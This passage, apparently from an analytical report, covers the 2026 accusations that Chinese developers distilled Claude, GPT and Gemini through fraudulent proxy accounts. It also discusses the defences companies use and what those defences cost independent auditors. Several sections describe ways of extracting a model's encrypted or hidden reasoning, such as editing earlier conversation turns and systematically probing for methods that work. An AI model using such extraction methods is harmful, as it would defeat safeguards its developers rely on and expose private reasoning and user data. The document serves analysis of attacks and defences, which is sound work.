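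An auditor who can fine-tune the company's own model through an API is in a better position, because the student might then share the teacher's base model. In principle, the student could reveal a trait that isn't visible in the teacher's answers. But the effect can vanish when the rank or system prompt changes, so failing to find a trait in the student would not show that the teacher lacks it.

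## The campaigns to train rival models on Claude, GPT and Gemini

DeepSeek trained the student models described in the last section on 800,000 examples. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made more than 151 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude between May and July, and had used Claude's reasoning to help train Alibaba's Qwen models. OpenAI, Google and three US government agencies have described similar campaigns, and every developer they have named is Chinese. They have fairly strong evidence that these developers collected answers in bulk, though outsiders can't check most of it, and much weaker evidence about how much the developers' models gained.

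### The accusations

Around the time DeepSeek released R1, in January 2025, OpenAI accused it of taking the hidden reasoning traces of OpenAI's models, according to Interconnects. OpenAI repeated the accusation in a memo to US lawmakers on 12 February 2026. In the memo, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of using "obfuscated methods" to get past OpenAI's defences, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Just Security quotes OpenAI telling a House committee that DeepSeek employees had "developed code to access U.S. AI models". Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to extract reasoning, but CNAS notes that Google didn't name the people behind it.

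Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 June, it wrote to senators about Alibaba. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic had not previously accused a major Chinese technology conglomerate, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. The September report covered seven developers, including Zhipu (known as Z.ai outside China), Xiaomi and SenseTime.

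Anthropic's two public reports give these figures:

| Developer | Period | Exchanges | What it sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before 23 February 2026 | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, bland answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Before 23 February 2026 | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Before 23 February 2026 | over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |
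| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | Coding sessions, grading |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | Reasoning traces |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, data cleaning, grading, hacking skills |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | Reasoning traces |

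Anthropic gave no count for SenseTime or for MiniMax's later activity. The totals are hard to compare because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges come to about 860,000 a day, roughly half of Alibaba's daily average. The June figure for Alibaba overlaps with the one in the table, so they can't be added.

In early September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun.

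On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that tricked the company's models into reproducing their reasoning in readable form, without breaking the encryption that protected it. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and that the number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI shut the operation down. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, and the company has since fixed it.

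### What the developers used Claude for

A developer can have a teacher model write training data, supply reasoning, clean existing data or grade a student model's attempts. Anthropic's reports include examples of all four.

Xiaomi had Claude write both sides of conversations between a programmer and an AI model. Other developers wanted tasks as well as answers, because reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of different problems for a model to practise on. DeepSeek asked Claude for inoffensive answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably did this to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

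The later campaigns mainly targeted reasoning. Alibaba's system made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and converted the results into examples for fine-tuning. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to recover reasoning that Anthropic's API had returned only in encrypted form. Lambert says answers would be very hard to train on without the reasoning behind them. In its earlier campaign, DeepSeek had asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer. This produces a plausible reconstruction that could teach a student model something, even though it may differ from how Claude reached the answer.

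Zhipu sent captured reasoning traces back through Claude to clean them for training. Anthropic counted 770,609 such exchanges in ten days in June.

A simple program can grade arithmetic, but some tasks need a very capable model to grade the answers. CNAS gives the example of converting a whole codebase to another programming language, where the grader must judge whether every feature still works. Zhipu used another American company's model to solve hacking challenges and Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the solutions. Zhipu had first tried Claude Fable, a stronger model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards interfered. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees chose the other two models because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

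Some of the activity was programming work rather than distillation. Alibaba also used Claude to build software for developing its own models, and the US agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and revise internal software. Many companies pay for Claude to do this kind of work, but Anthropic doesn't sell Claude to companies in China.

### Proxy services and other people's conversations

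Chinese developers reach Claude through proxy services, which people in the trade call "transfer stations". Anthropic reports that these services open thousands of accounts using false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

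CNAS describes a well-developed business in reselling access to AI models. Free software handles the credentials and billing, rented servers in Hong Kong and Singapore disguise where requests come from, and sellers advertise on shopping sites such as Taobao. The biggest reseller of Claude access has completed over 50,000 transactions. A service called CloseAI lists the cost of bans among its standard operating expenses. Many customers only want help with coding or translation, and their requests make the distillation harder to spot. Legitimate routing services such as OpenRouter can also hide who sent a request, because they may forward it under the service's own credentials.

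A proxy operator can save its customers' conversations with Claude and sell them, which lets a developer train on Claude's answers without querying Claude. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges with Claude.

Anthropic also says MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company to harvest conversations. Part of its reasoning is that the service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's own. This is weak evidence of the motive, because a proxy service run purely for profit might also concentrate on models its customers can't buy directly.

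Some people whose conversations ended up in this trade had not chosen to use Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded almost 300,000 requests from Kimi customers to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model but later replayed their saved sessions through Claude.

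Forwarding gives a developer realistic prompts as well as answers. Lambert says finding good prompts is often the hardest part of building a training set. Forwarding could also explain why some customers saw a Chinese model call itself Claude.

The forwarded conversations contained private data. Xiaomi's included names, contact details and company information from hundreds of users, and many of these conversations had come through routing services popular in the United States and Europe. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. A DeepSeek customer exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. If Anthropic's account is right, the customers were more clearly wronged than Anthropic was. Anthropic, a company they had not chosen to deal with,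 also examined their files and published descriptions of some of those files.

### What account records can establish

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress and compared its timing with the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, so the switch is much weaker evidence than the links to named staff.

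Such records don't usually show how the answers were used, but the September report may be based on better evidence, because some developers had Claude do the training work. SenseTime, for example, had Claude write its distillation pipeline and launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic doesn't say how much it relied on these sessions, but anyone reading them could see what the data was for.

Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Anthropic has published descriptions and sample prompts, but not the account records that tie the traffic to each company. It also reports no test of the Qwen models themselves, such as the method described earlier that compares two versions of a suspected student. OpenAI's attribution is vaguer, because it linked only a "core cluster" of the July activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected.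 Johnson points out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for even that link. OpenAI said it was withholding further information for security reasons. That is understandable, because explaining how it detects campaigns would help people avoid detection, but it could still let an independent examiner see the records in confidence.

The exchange counts don't measure how many training examples the campaigns produced. Moonshot's total may include forwarded requests that it never saved, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it already had, and some of Alibaba's accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The counts probably also leave out many exchanges. Amazon sells access to Claude through its own cloud and promises customers that it won't share their inputs and outputs with model developers, so Anthropic may not be able to see a campaign that runs there.

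The accusers also have commercial interests, since their products compete with Chinese models that are cheap or free. Anthropic supports export controls on advanced chips, and its February report argues that Chinese progress doesn't prove the controls have failed, because it depends "in significant part" on American models. Fortune (2026) reported that the Alibaba allegations had brought tighter controls back into consideration. These interests are a reason to want independent checks, but they don't make the logs false. Anthropic also had a reason to keep quiet, since investors may not like hearing how much of its model's output a rival can collect.

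The government advisory doesn't settle the matter, because it lists the models and skills that DeepSeek and Moonshot supposedly targeted without explaining how the agencies know. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek took data from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so either the dates or the list must be wrong. The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI published as an open-weight model.

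The agencies also say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which it released on 16 July. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to affect K3. Anthropic's report doesn't support the claim either, since it says that only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos models and describes no attempt on Fable other than Zhipu's.

### Replies from China

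The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter. Moonshot did not reply to CyberScoop before the site published its July article about the accusations over Kimi K3.

China's Ministry of Commerce answered for them in July, rejecting the accusations and arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, the Georgetown centre that Toner leads. After the advisory came out, a foreign ministry spokesperson also dismissed its claims as "unfounded accusations and smears" (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

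Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the commerce ministry's second reply. The ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique, accused the United States of double standards, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The reply didn't address the specific claims about fraudulent accounts and forwarded requests.

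The charge of double standards has some merit. Lambert's Interconnects essay *The distillation panic* says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned in large part from Chinese open-weight models. It also quotes Elon Musk, who answered "Partly" when OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. The Nvidia example is weaker, since anyone can download an open-weight model without lying about who they are. Lambert argues that the Chinese developers' offence was how they got the data, and would call it "jailbreaking or abuse" so that people don't come to associate ordinary distillation with crime.

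### How much distillation matters

The US agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development. They argue that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

Nathan Lambert disagrees that distillation is so important, and offered the first public estimate of the amount of data involved. In a February essay for Interconnects, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for the campaigns that Anthropic had just reported. MiniMax and Moonshot collected nearly all of them. The Allen Institute fine-tuned its Olmo 3 model on 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought ten times as much would be reasonable, so the data could have helped MiniMax and Moonshot noticeably. DeepSeek's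 150,000 exchanges, about 1.5 to 4 billion tokens on the same assumption, would have had a "negligible" effect.

CNAS used the same estimate to argue that the campaigns mattered a great deal. It says that even split evenly three ways, the total is larger "by orders of magnitude" than the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. But a third of the total is 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is only 8 to 21 times as much. An even split is also misleading, because DeepSeek's share was smaller than the R1 dataset.

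Lambert wrote before the larger campaigns became public, but on the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. Open projects use far fewer for fine-tuning. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* puts OpenThoughts 3, a large public set of reasoning examples, at 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens. Unless Alibaba works on a vastly bigger scale, most of its exchanges probably didn't become training examples. Lambert says that in most distillation, developers use a great many tokens to process data and keep only a few good ones. Volume is therefore a poor measure of benefit, though it is some evidence of it, since Alibaba presumably wouldn't have gone to this much trouble for nothing.

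CNAS makes a similar argument about the February campaigns, which it says would be "a remarkable strategic error" if they weren't working. It also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts, and it points out that China has fewer businesses selling expert-written training data. These are good reasons to think distillation is worth the money, though it need not be the core of a company's strategy. Lambert notes that buying answers through an API provides more computing power when chips are scarce, and that getting round a ban on API access is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

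Other sceptics think Chinese developers would cope if they lost access to the outputs of American models. Beren expects no massive disruption. The newsletter Interconnected predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent developers most, because big technology companies have plenty of their own data. It also expects Chinese suppliers of training data to appear once there is enough demand. The size of Alibaba's campaign counts slightly against the newsletter's prediction, because Alibaba is the sort of company that should need Claude least. Kevin Xu, an investor whom Lambert quotes in *The distillation panic*, suggests that American companies might even benefit from the copying, because developers who depend on it may never learn how to take the lead.

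CNAS explains why nobody can settle this question conclusively. Training a model twice is expensive, as the last section described, and the distilled data is scattered across several American companies' systems. Any result might also soon be out of date, because using a teacher model to grade problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve probably has a different effect from using it to grade problems that take 10 million.

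Comparing finished models doesn't reveal much about how far distillation helped either. Chinese models come closer to American ones on practical coding tests such as SWE-bench Verified than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could explain this, because coding skill may be easier to copy. But Chinese developers might also have put their limited resources into coding because customers pay for it. CNAS says that outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the companies' models and data. Governments may still know enough to act, as CNAS argues. But the agencies' statement that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy goes well beyond the evidence that the agencies and the American companies have published.

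### How the campaigns compare with audits

Independent studies usually need far fewer answers than these campaigns collected. The test of which model a provider really serves used about 250 answers from each endpoint, and running GPQA Diamond ten times takes 1,980. A large fairness audit used 5,000 queries. Alibaba's exchanges would have been enough for about 30,000 audits of that size.

The smaller campaigns are not so easy to tell from research by volume. Google's 100,000 prompts would cover 20 such audits, and a team comparing many models on several tests could plausibly send that many. In the experiments on estimating a model's width without logit bias, a typical run used about 400 billion tokens, which equals Lambert's highest estimate for all the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. (The researchers hosted the models themselves, so no company had to decide whether to block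 the queries.)

Counting requests per account can make an honest researcher look more suspicious than someone copying a model. The users OpenAI flagged on 24 and 25 July sent an average of four prompts each. An auditor who sends 5,000 queries from one account under a real name is much more conspicuous. Alibaba's accounts were busier, with around 850 exchanges a day each at the campaign's peak, but an automated audit could reach that rate too.

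The content of the requests can also be ambiguous. Anthropic describes a developer that sent over 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract Claude's reasoning, and then used the successful methods in a larger campaign. A safety researcher might run the same experiment to test how well Anthropic protects that reasoning, but would then report the successful methods to the company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that common methods of extracting reasoning also have benign uses, and that this makes distillation hard to detect.

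## Defences against distillation and what they cost independent researchers

AI companies have responded to these campaigns by making their models' answers harder to collect and less useful for training. Anthropic has published the most about its defences. It uses classifiers to detect suspicious traffic, identity checks, summaries in place of full reasoning traces, and a rule called preserved thinking that rejects some edited conversations. These defences also affect people who study Claude from outside.

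### How much Anthropic's defences stopped

Early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest from Claude by around 90 to 99%, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026). The company also said distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, which is an equivalent reduction, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

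If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges fell by 99%, 1.5 million would remain, which may still be enough to be useful to a copyist. DeepSeek trained R1's student models on 800,000 samples, and the s1 project got large gains in mathematics from 1,000. The remaining exchanges would be much less useful, though, if they contained little usable reasoning. Anthropic can also count only the distillation it detects, and a developer that gave up on Claude may have moved to another company's model. So the figures are good evidence that copying Claude has become harder, but weaker evidence that Chinese developers now learn much less from American models.

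Anthropic argues that the defences protect the public as well as its business, because companies have released distilled models without safeguards that match the models' abilities.

### Traffic classifiers

A traffic classifier is a program that judges whether requests look like part of a distillation campaign. In February Anthropic said the "volume, structure, and focus" of the campaigns' prompts set them apart from normal use. The senders made many requests about a few skills, in much the same form.

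Many audits look like this too. The loan applications in the earlier postcode example are nearly all alike. Varying the wording would make the traffic look more natural but the measurement less precise. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. A graduate student who opens an account for one study and runs every query over a weekend would fit that description.

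The classifiers produce fewer than 0.1% false positives, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). If this means they wrongly flag fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand, ten million legitimate requests would produce up to 10,000 errors. Customers may have to pay for a wrongly blocked request even though they get no response.

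At that rate, an audit of 5,000 queries would lose about five answers, which hardly matters. But auditors probably face a higher rate than the average customer. Suppose, using invented figures, that auditors send 20,000 of the ten million requests and the classifiers wrongly block 10% of them, or 2,000. If the other 8,000 errors affect other customers, the overall rate is still 0.1%, but an auditor's request is about 125 times as likely to be wrongly blocked as anyone else's. The errors would also tend to cluster, because a template that triggers the classifier once will probably trigger it again.

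A company can reduce such errors by checking twice. Anthropic screens every exchange for dangerous content with a classifier that needs little compute, and sends only the flagged ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more. If the first wrongly flags 5% of legitimate exchanges and the second wrongly confirms 2% of those, only 0.1% of legitimate exchanges are wrongly refused (these figures are also invented). Anthropic describes this design for misuse, and its distillation classifiers may work differently.

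If the classifiers succeed in deterring distillers, a larger share of the requests they flag will be legitimate, even if their error rates stay the same. Suppose distillers send a million requests alongside ten million legitimate ones, and the classifiers flag 90% of the distillers' requests and 0.1% of the legitimate ones. They flag 900,000 requests correctly and 10,000 wrongly, so about 1% of the flagged requests are legitimate. If the distillers then cut back to 10,000 requests, the classifiers flag 9,000 correctly and still flag 10,000 wrongly, so more than half of the flagged requests are legitimate. A company that bans accounts based on these flags would need to review each case more carefully as distillation campaigns shrink.

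The charge for a blocked request matters little in most audits. Missing answers do more harm if the classifiers block some kinds of question more often than others, because the remaining sample is then unrepresentative. Auditors can at least count the visible blocks and report them.

### Identity checks

Anthropic has tightened its checks on who opens accounts, because banning an account achieves little if its owner can open another. As part of this, it has made verification stricter for educational and research accounts, which are an obvious choice for a company that wants to hide that it is collecting training data.

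The checks work partly by cutting off proxy services, which some academics use. Lawfare reports that professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China use these services and pay as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price. Some of the academics could switch to official access if they had the money, but others live where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude and would have to study open-weight models instead.

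This does not seem purely a loss to science, because a researcher who uses a proxy service may be publishing results from the wrong model and contributing to somebody's training data. Identity checks also make auditing harder in every country. An auditor who must give a name and institution can no longer test the service as an ordinary customer would, and the company can prepare for the auditor's questions.

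### Preserved thinking

Customers' programs send Claude's encrypted reasoning back on each turn in what Anthropic calls "thinking blocks". Distillers found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the earlier conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that each block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails. A customer can choose to have the affected blocks removed instead, but Claude then answers without its earlier reasoning and often uses many more tokens.

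The rule covers all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other models, including Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation from new accounts. It also applies to customers who use Claude through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

Anthropic acknowledges that people edit conversations for legitimate reasons. Programs that run Claude on long tasks often replace old messages with a summary, insert reminders, or change the available tools partway through. Anthropic has built other ways to summarise old messages and change tools.

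Most audits are unaffected, since they send a fresh prompt each time and there is no earlier reasoning to protect. The rule hinders experiments on long conversations. Suppose Claude, working as an office assistant, deletes a file on its eighth turn, and a researcher suspects that an email in the second turn prompted it. The simplest test is to remove the email, leave everything else unchanged and see whether Claude still deletes the file, but the API now rejects that request.

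The researcher could remove Claude's earlier reasoning from both versions of the conversation. The comparison would be fair, but it would test Claude without reasoning it would normally have. Or the researcher could run both versions from the beginning. Claude's replies would vary by chance at every turn, so the experiment would need many more runs and cost more.

On four models, including Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5, only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, can use that block. This stops distillers from moving harvested conversations to a new account after a ban. It also protects privacy, because the reasoning may contain personal information that isn't visible in the transcript. But if one university publishes a transcript and another tries to continue it from the same point, the API drops the reasoning without returning an error, so the second team may not realise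 that it is testing Claude under different conditions.

### Answers altered in secret

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended a measure that would be much worse for auditors. They want companies to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts", so that copyists gain less from them.

The practical argument for secrecy is that a ban prompts a developer to move to new accounts, as Alibaba did. A developer that doesn't know it has been detected has no reason to move, and may spend months training on bad data.

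Reports of the advisory describe two limits on degrading answers. According to Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, the measure is meant for "high-confidence" malicious requests. TNW's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that companies would tell legitimate researchers about it. TNW still objects that every false positive gives an ordinary customer worse answers, and the customer has no way to know.

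Invented figures show what this could do to an audit. Suppose that a model gives dangerous medical advice in 5% of its answers to a certain kind of question. The company mistakes the auditor for a distiller and replaces a fifth of the answers, chosen at random, with ones that don't contain the advice. The auditor measures

(0.8 × 5%) + (0.2 × 0%) = 4%

With 5,000 queries, the auditor finds about 200 dangerous answers instead of 250. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.5% to 4.5%, which excludes the true rate of 5%. Sending more queries would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate. An auditor who knew about the replacements could divide the measured rate by 0.8 to recover the true one, but the company keeps them secret.

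The error could also reverse a comparison between models. If a rival's model gives the advice 4.5% of the time and nobody has altered its answers, the auditor will rank the more dangerous model as safer. Other alterations would cause different errors. For instance, making the answers less competent would lead an auditor to underestimate how much the model could help a hacker.

An auditor could look for alterations by sending the same prompts from several accounts and comparing the answers. Tests that detect substituted models could help, but some miss changes that affect only a fifth of the answers. Using several accounts also makes an auditor look more like a distiller.

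Copyists may be better placed than auditors to notice when a model's answers have been secretly altered. The agencies say that the Chinese companies already use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect such countermeasures. A developer collecting solutions to maths problems can check them and throw out the bad ones, but an auditor measuring how often a model gives dangerous advice has no list of correct results to compare with. Secret alterations could therefore do more damage to audits than to the training they are aimed at.

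Telling legitimate researchers would solve the problem for those the company recognises, but not for a journalist or student it has never heard of.

Anthropic had already provoked a dispute over hidden interventions in June, when it released Claude Fable 5. In the system card, which describes the model's abilities and safeguards, Anthropic said it would, without notifying users, limit the model's usefulness for developing frontier language models. It could do this by modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or applying a small amount of extra training. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage".

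Anthropic backed down within days. It told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would now visibly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that the API would return a reason. The company said "We made the wrong tradeoff" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Willison, a software developer, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction altogether. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, wrote on X that if Anthropic wanted to slow AI's self-improvement, it should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it.

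WinBuzzer (2026) describes the hidden limits as a defence against distillation, but the system card treated distillation separately and said that those interventions would be visible. WinBuzzer reports researchers' concern that hidden degradation could distort evaluations, which applies whether or not the aim is to prevent distillation. It also reports that people can probe visible safeguards more easily and that classifiers may flag more innocent requests while Anthropic improves them. These are real drawbacks of openness, but customers who see a refusal can complain, which helps the company find its classifiers' mistakes. Three months after Anthropic's apology, the agencies were recommending that companies secretly alter answers.

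### Answers that spoil or mark a student

Instead of deciding who is a distiller, a company could change the answers it gives to everybody, so that they are still useful to read but bad to train on. Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). Their method changes how the teacher picks each token. It uses a small open model as a stand-in for the unknown student, and a second copy of that model whose weights they have nudged in the direction that makes it worse at some task, such as mathematics. Each possible next token x gets a score:

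Δ(x) = [log p_worse(x) − log p_small(x)] / ε

Here ε is the size of the nudge. The score is high for tokens that the worsened copy likes more than the original does, and training on such tokens should push a student the same way. At temperature 1, the teacher then samples with probability proportional to

p_teacher(x) · exp(λ · Δ(x))

where λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose that λ is 1 and the teacher is choosing between two reasonable ways to continue a solution:

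| Token | Teacher's probability | Δ | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0.60 | −0.5 | 0.364 | 0.36 |
| "then" | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.659 | 0.64 |

The reader gets an acceptable word in either case, but the student is now trained more often on the word that does more harm to its learning. A token to which the teacher assigns a very low probability stays rare unless λ is very large, so the teacher can keep most of its accuracy.

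In tests on maths problems, students trained on these traces did much worse than students trained on the same teacher's normal output, even though the students came from a different model family than the stand-in. The teacher also lost some accuracy, and the loss grew as λ increased. Simply making the teacher's sampling more random reduced its accuracy more for the same damage to the student. The method also requires running the small model twice for every token.

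In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), Ma, Yeoh and colleagues let the teacher finish its reasoning and then rewrite it. Their simplest version instructs a language model to do the rewriting. They report that this strongly reduced what students learned, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. They could also plant a signature in the rewritten traces and later detect it in a student, with almost no false alarms. Antidistillation fingerprinting, mentioned earlier, reduces quality only a little for a given strength of detection, according to its developers.

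A surrogate is a student model, so any method that spoils students in general will also spoil an auditor's surrogate. Its errors might then reflect the defence rather than the original model. Rewriting the traces also makes them less useful as evidence of how the model reasons, even if every final answer is correct, because the text is no longer what the model wrote.

Fingerprinting looks like the best compromise because it lets an auditor use the answers and train a surrogate, while giving the owner evidence if a competitor does the same. However, detecting a fingerprint usually requires a secret key, so outsiders would have to trust the owner's result or ask someone independent to repeat the test.

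By February, Anthropic was working on safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for unauthorised distillation. It hasn't said that it uses any of these published methods.

### Hidden reasoning

Companies and researchers disagree most about reasoning traces, because both copyists and auditors value them highly. A student model can learn from a trace how to solve a problem. An auditor can use it to see that a model has noticed it is being tested, or that it reached the right answer by a shortcut it doesn't mention in its reply.

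OpenAI hid the reasoning traces from the start, showing users only a summary when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, gave several reasons, including competitive advantage and safety. OpenAI wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs of, for example, manipulation, and thought this would work only if it didn't train the model to make its reasoning presentable. But it also didn't want users to see what the model might write without that training.

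Some users tried to get o1 to reveal its reasoning anyway. Ars Technica reported that month that OpenAI had emailed them warnings and threatened to withdraw their access to the model. Some people said they received a warning just for using the words "reasoning trace". Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's bug bounty programmes for generative AI, also received one and complained that it hindered safety testing. OpenAI had no obvious way to tell from the prompts alone whether he was testing the model's safety or trying to copy it.

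Other companies were more open at first. According to Interconnects, Google let users see the reasoning traces of its early Gemini reasoning models but quickly hid them, probably for fear of distillation. Interconnects also notes that prominent early research had built on those traces. The s1 project, for example, trained its student model on them. Other researchers can no longer collect new Gemini traces in the same way. Anthropic stopped returning full traces after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

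Outsiders can still estimate how much of the reasoning is missing. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compared the number of characters a model returned with the number of tokens billed. Open-weight models, which show their full traces, gave about 3 to 3.4 characters per token. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 2.8, so most of its trace was probably intact, with perhaps some filtering. If a customer pays for 10,000 tokens and receives 3,000 characters, the company has clearly withheld most of the reasoning. The token count shows how much the model wrote, but not what it wrote about.

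For most safety research, a summary is a poor substitute for the full reasoning trace. The model that writes the summary may leave out the one sentence a researcher is looking for, such as one about the possibility that Claude is being tested. Full traces may also be incomplete, because a model may not write down everything that influenced its answer, but researchers need them to find out how often that happens.

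For almost two years, hiding reasoning probably hindered honest researchers more than determined copyists. Researchers who obeyed the rules got only summaries, while several Chinese developers got the reasoning anyway, according to Anthropic. Judging by Anthropic's October figures, this seems to be changing. If the figures hold up, the companies can now claim a real benefit from hiding reasoning, but researchers are no closer to seeing the reasoning traces.

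OpenAI's safety argument is a reason not to show raw reasoning traces to the general public, but it doesn't justify keeping them from everyone. A researcher who wants to know whether a model manipulates people needs the same evidence that OpenAI wanted for its own monitoring. The risk of distillation is a stronger argument for withholding traces, because a student model can learn from 1,000 of them and a company can't take them back after releasing them.

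Some research could be done without releasing any traces. Anthropic's customers already store their encrypted thinking blocks. A researcher could send Anthropic the blocks from an experiment and a program that counts how many mention being tested, and Anthropic could run the program and return only the count. This resembles Shevlane's proposal that developers run outsiders' tools on their models. The count would be almost useless for training a rival model, but the researcher would have to trust Anthropic to run the program honestly.

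## Terms-of-service bans on distillation, and whether contract and copyright law support them

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also try to prevent copying through their terms of service, which forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers and restrict reverse engineering and some kinds of automated collection. These terms apply to auditors as well as to people copying a model. The companies can't rely much on copyright law to enforce the bans, so enforcement depends largely on whether the person who copied the model had agreed to the terms.

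### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover individuals who use ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI's services agreement and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses, and researchers who use an API. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) is the equivalent for Gemini, and Google (2026) also publishes general terms for its services.

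| Terms | Training a model on the answers | Extraction and reverse engineering | Automated collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals (January 2026) | No "models that compete with OpenAI" | No attempts to discover a model's "underlying components", unless the law overrides the ban | No extracting output "automatically or programmatically" |
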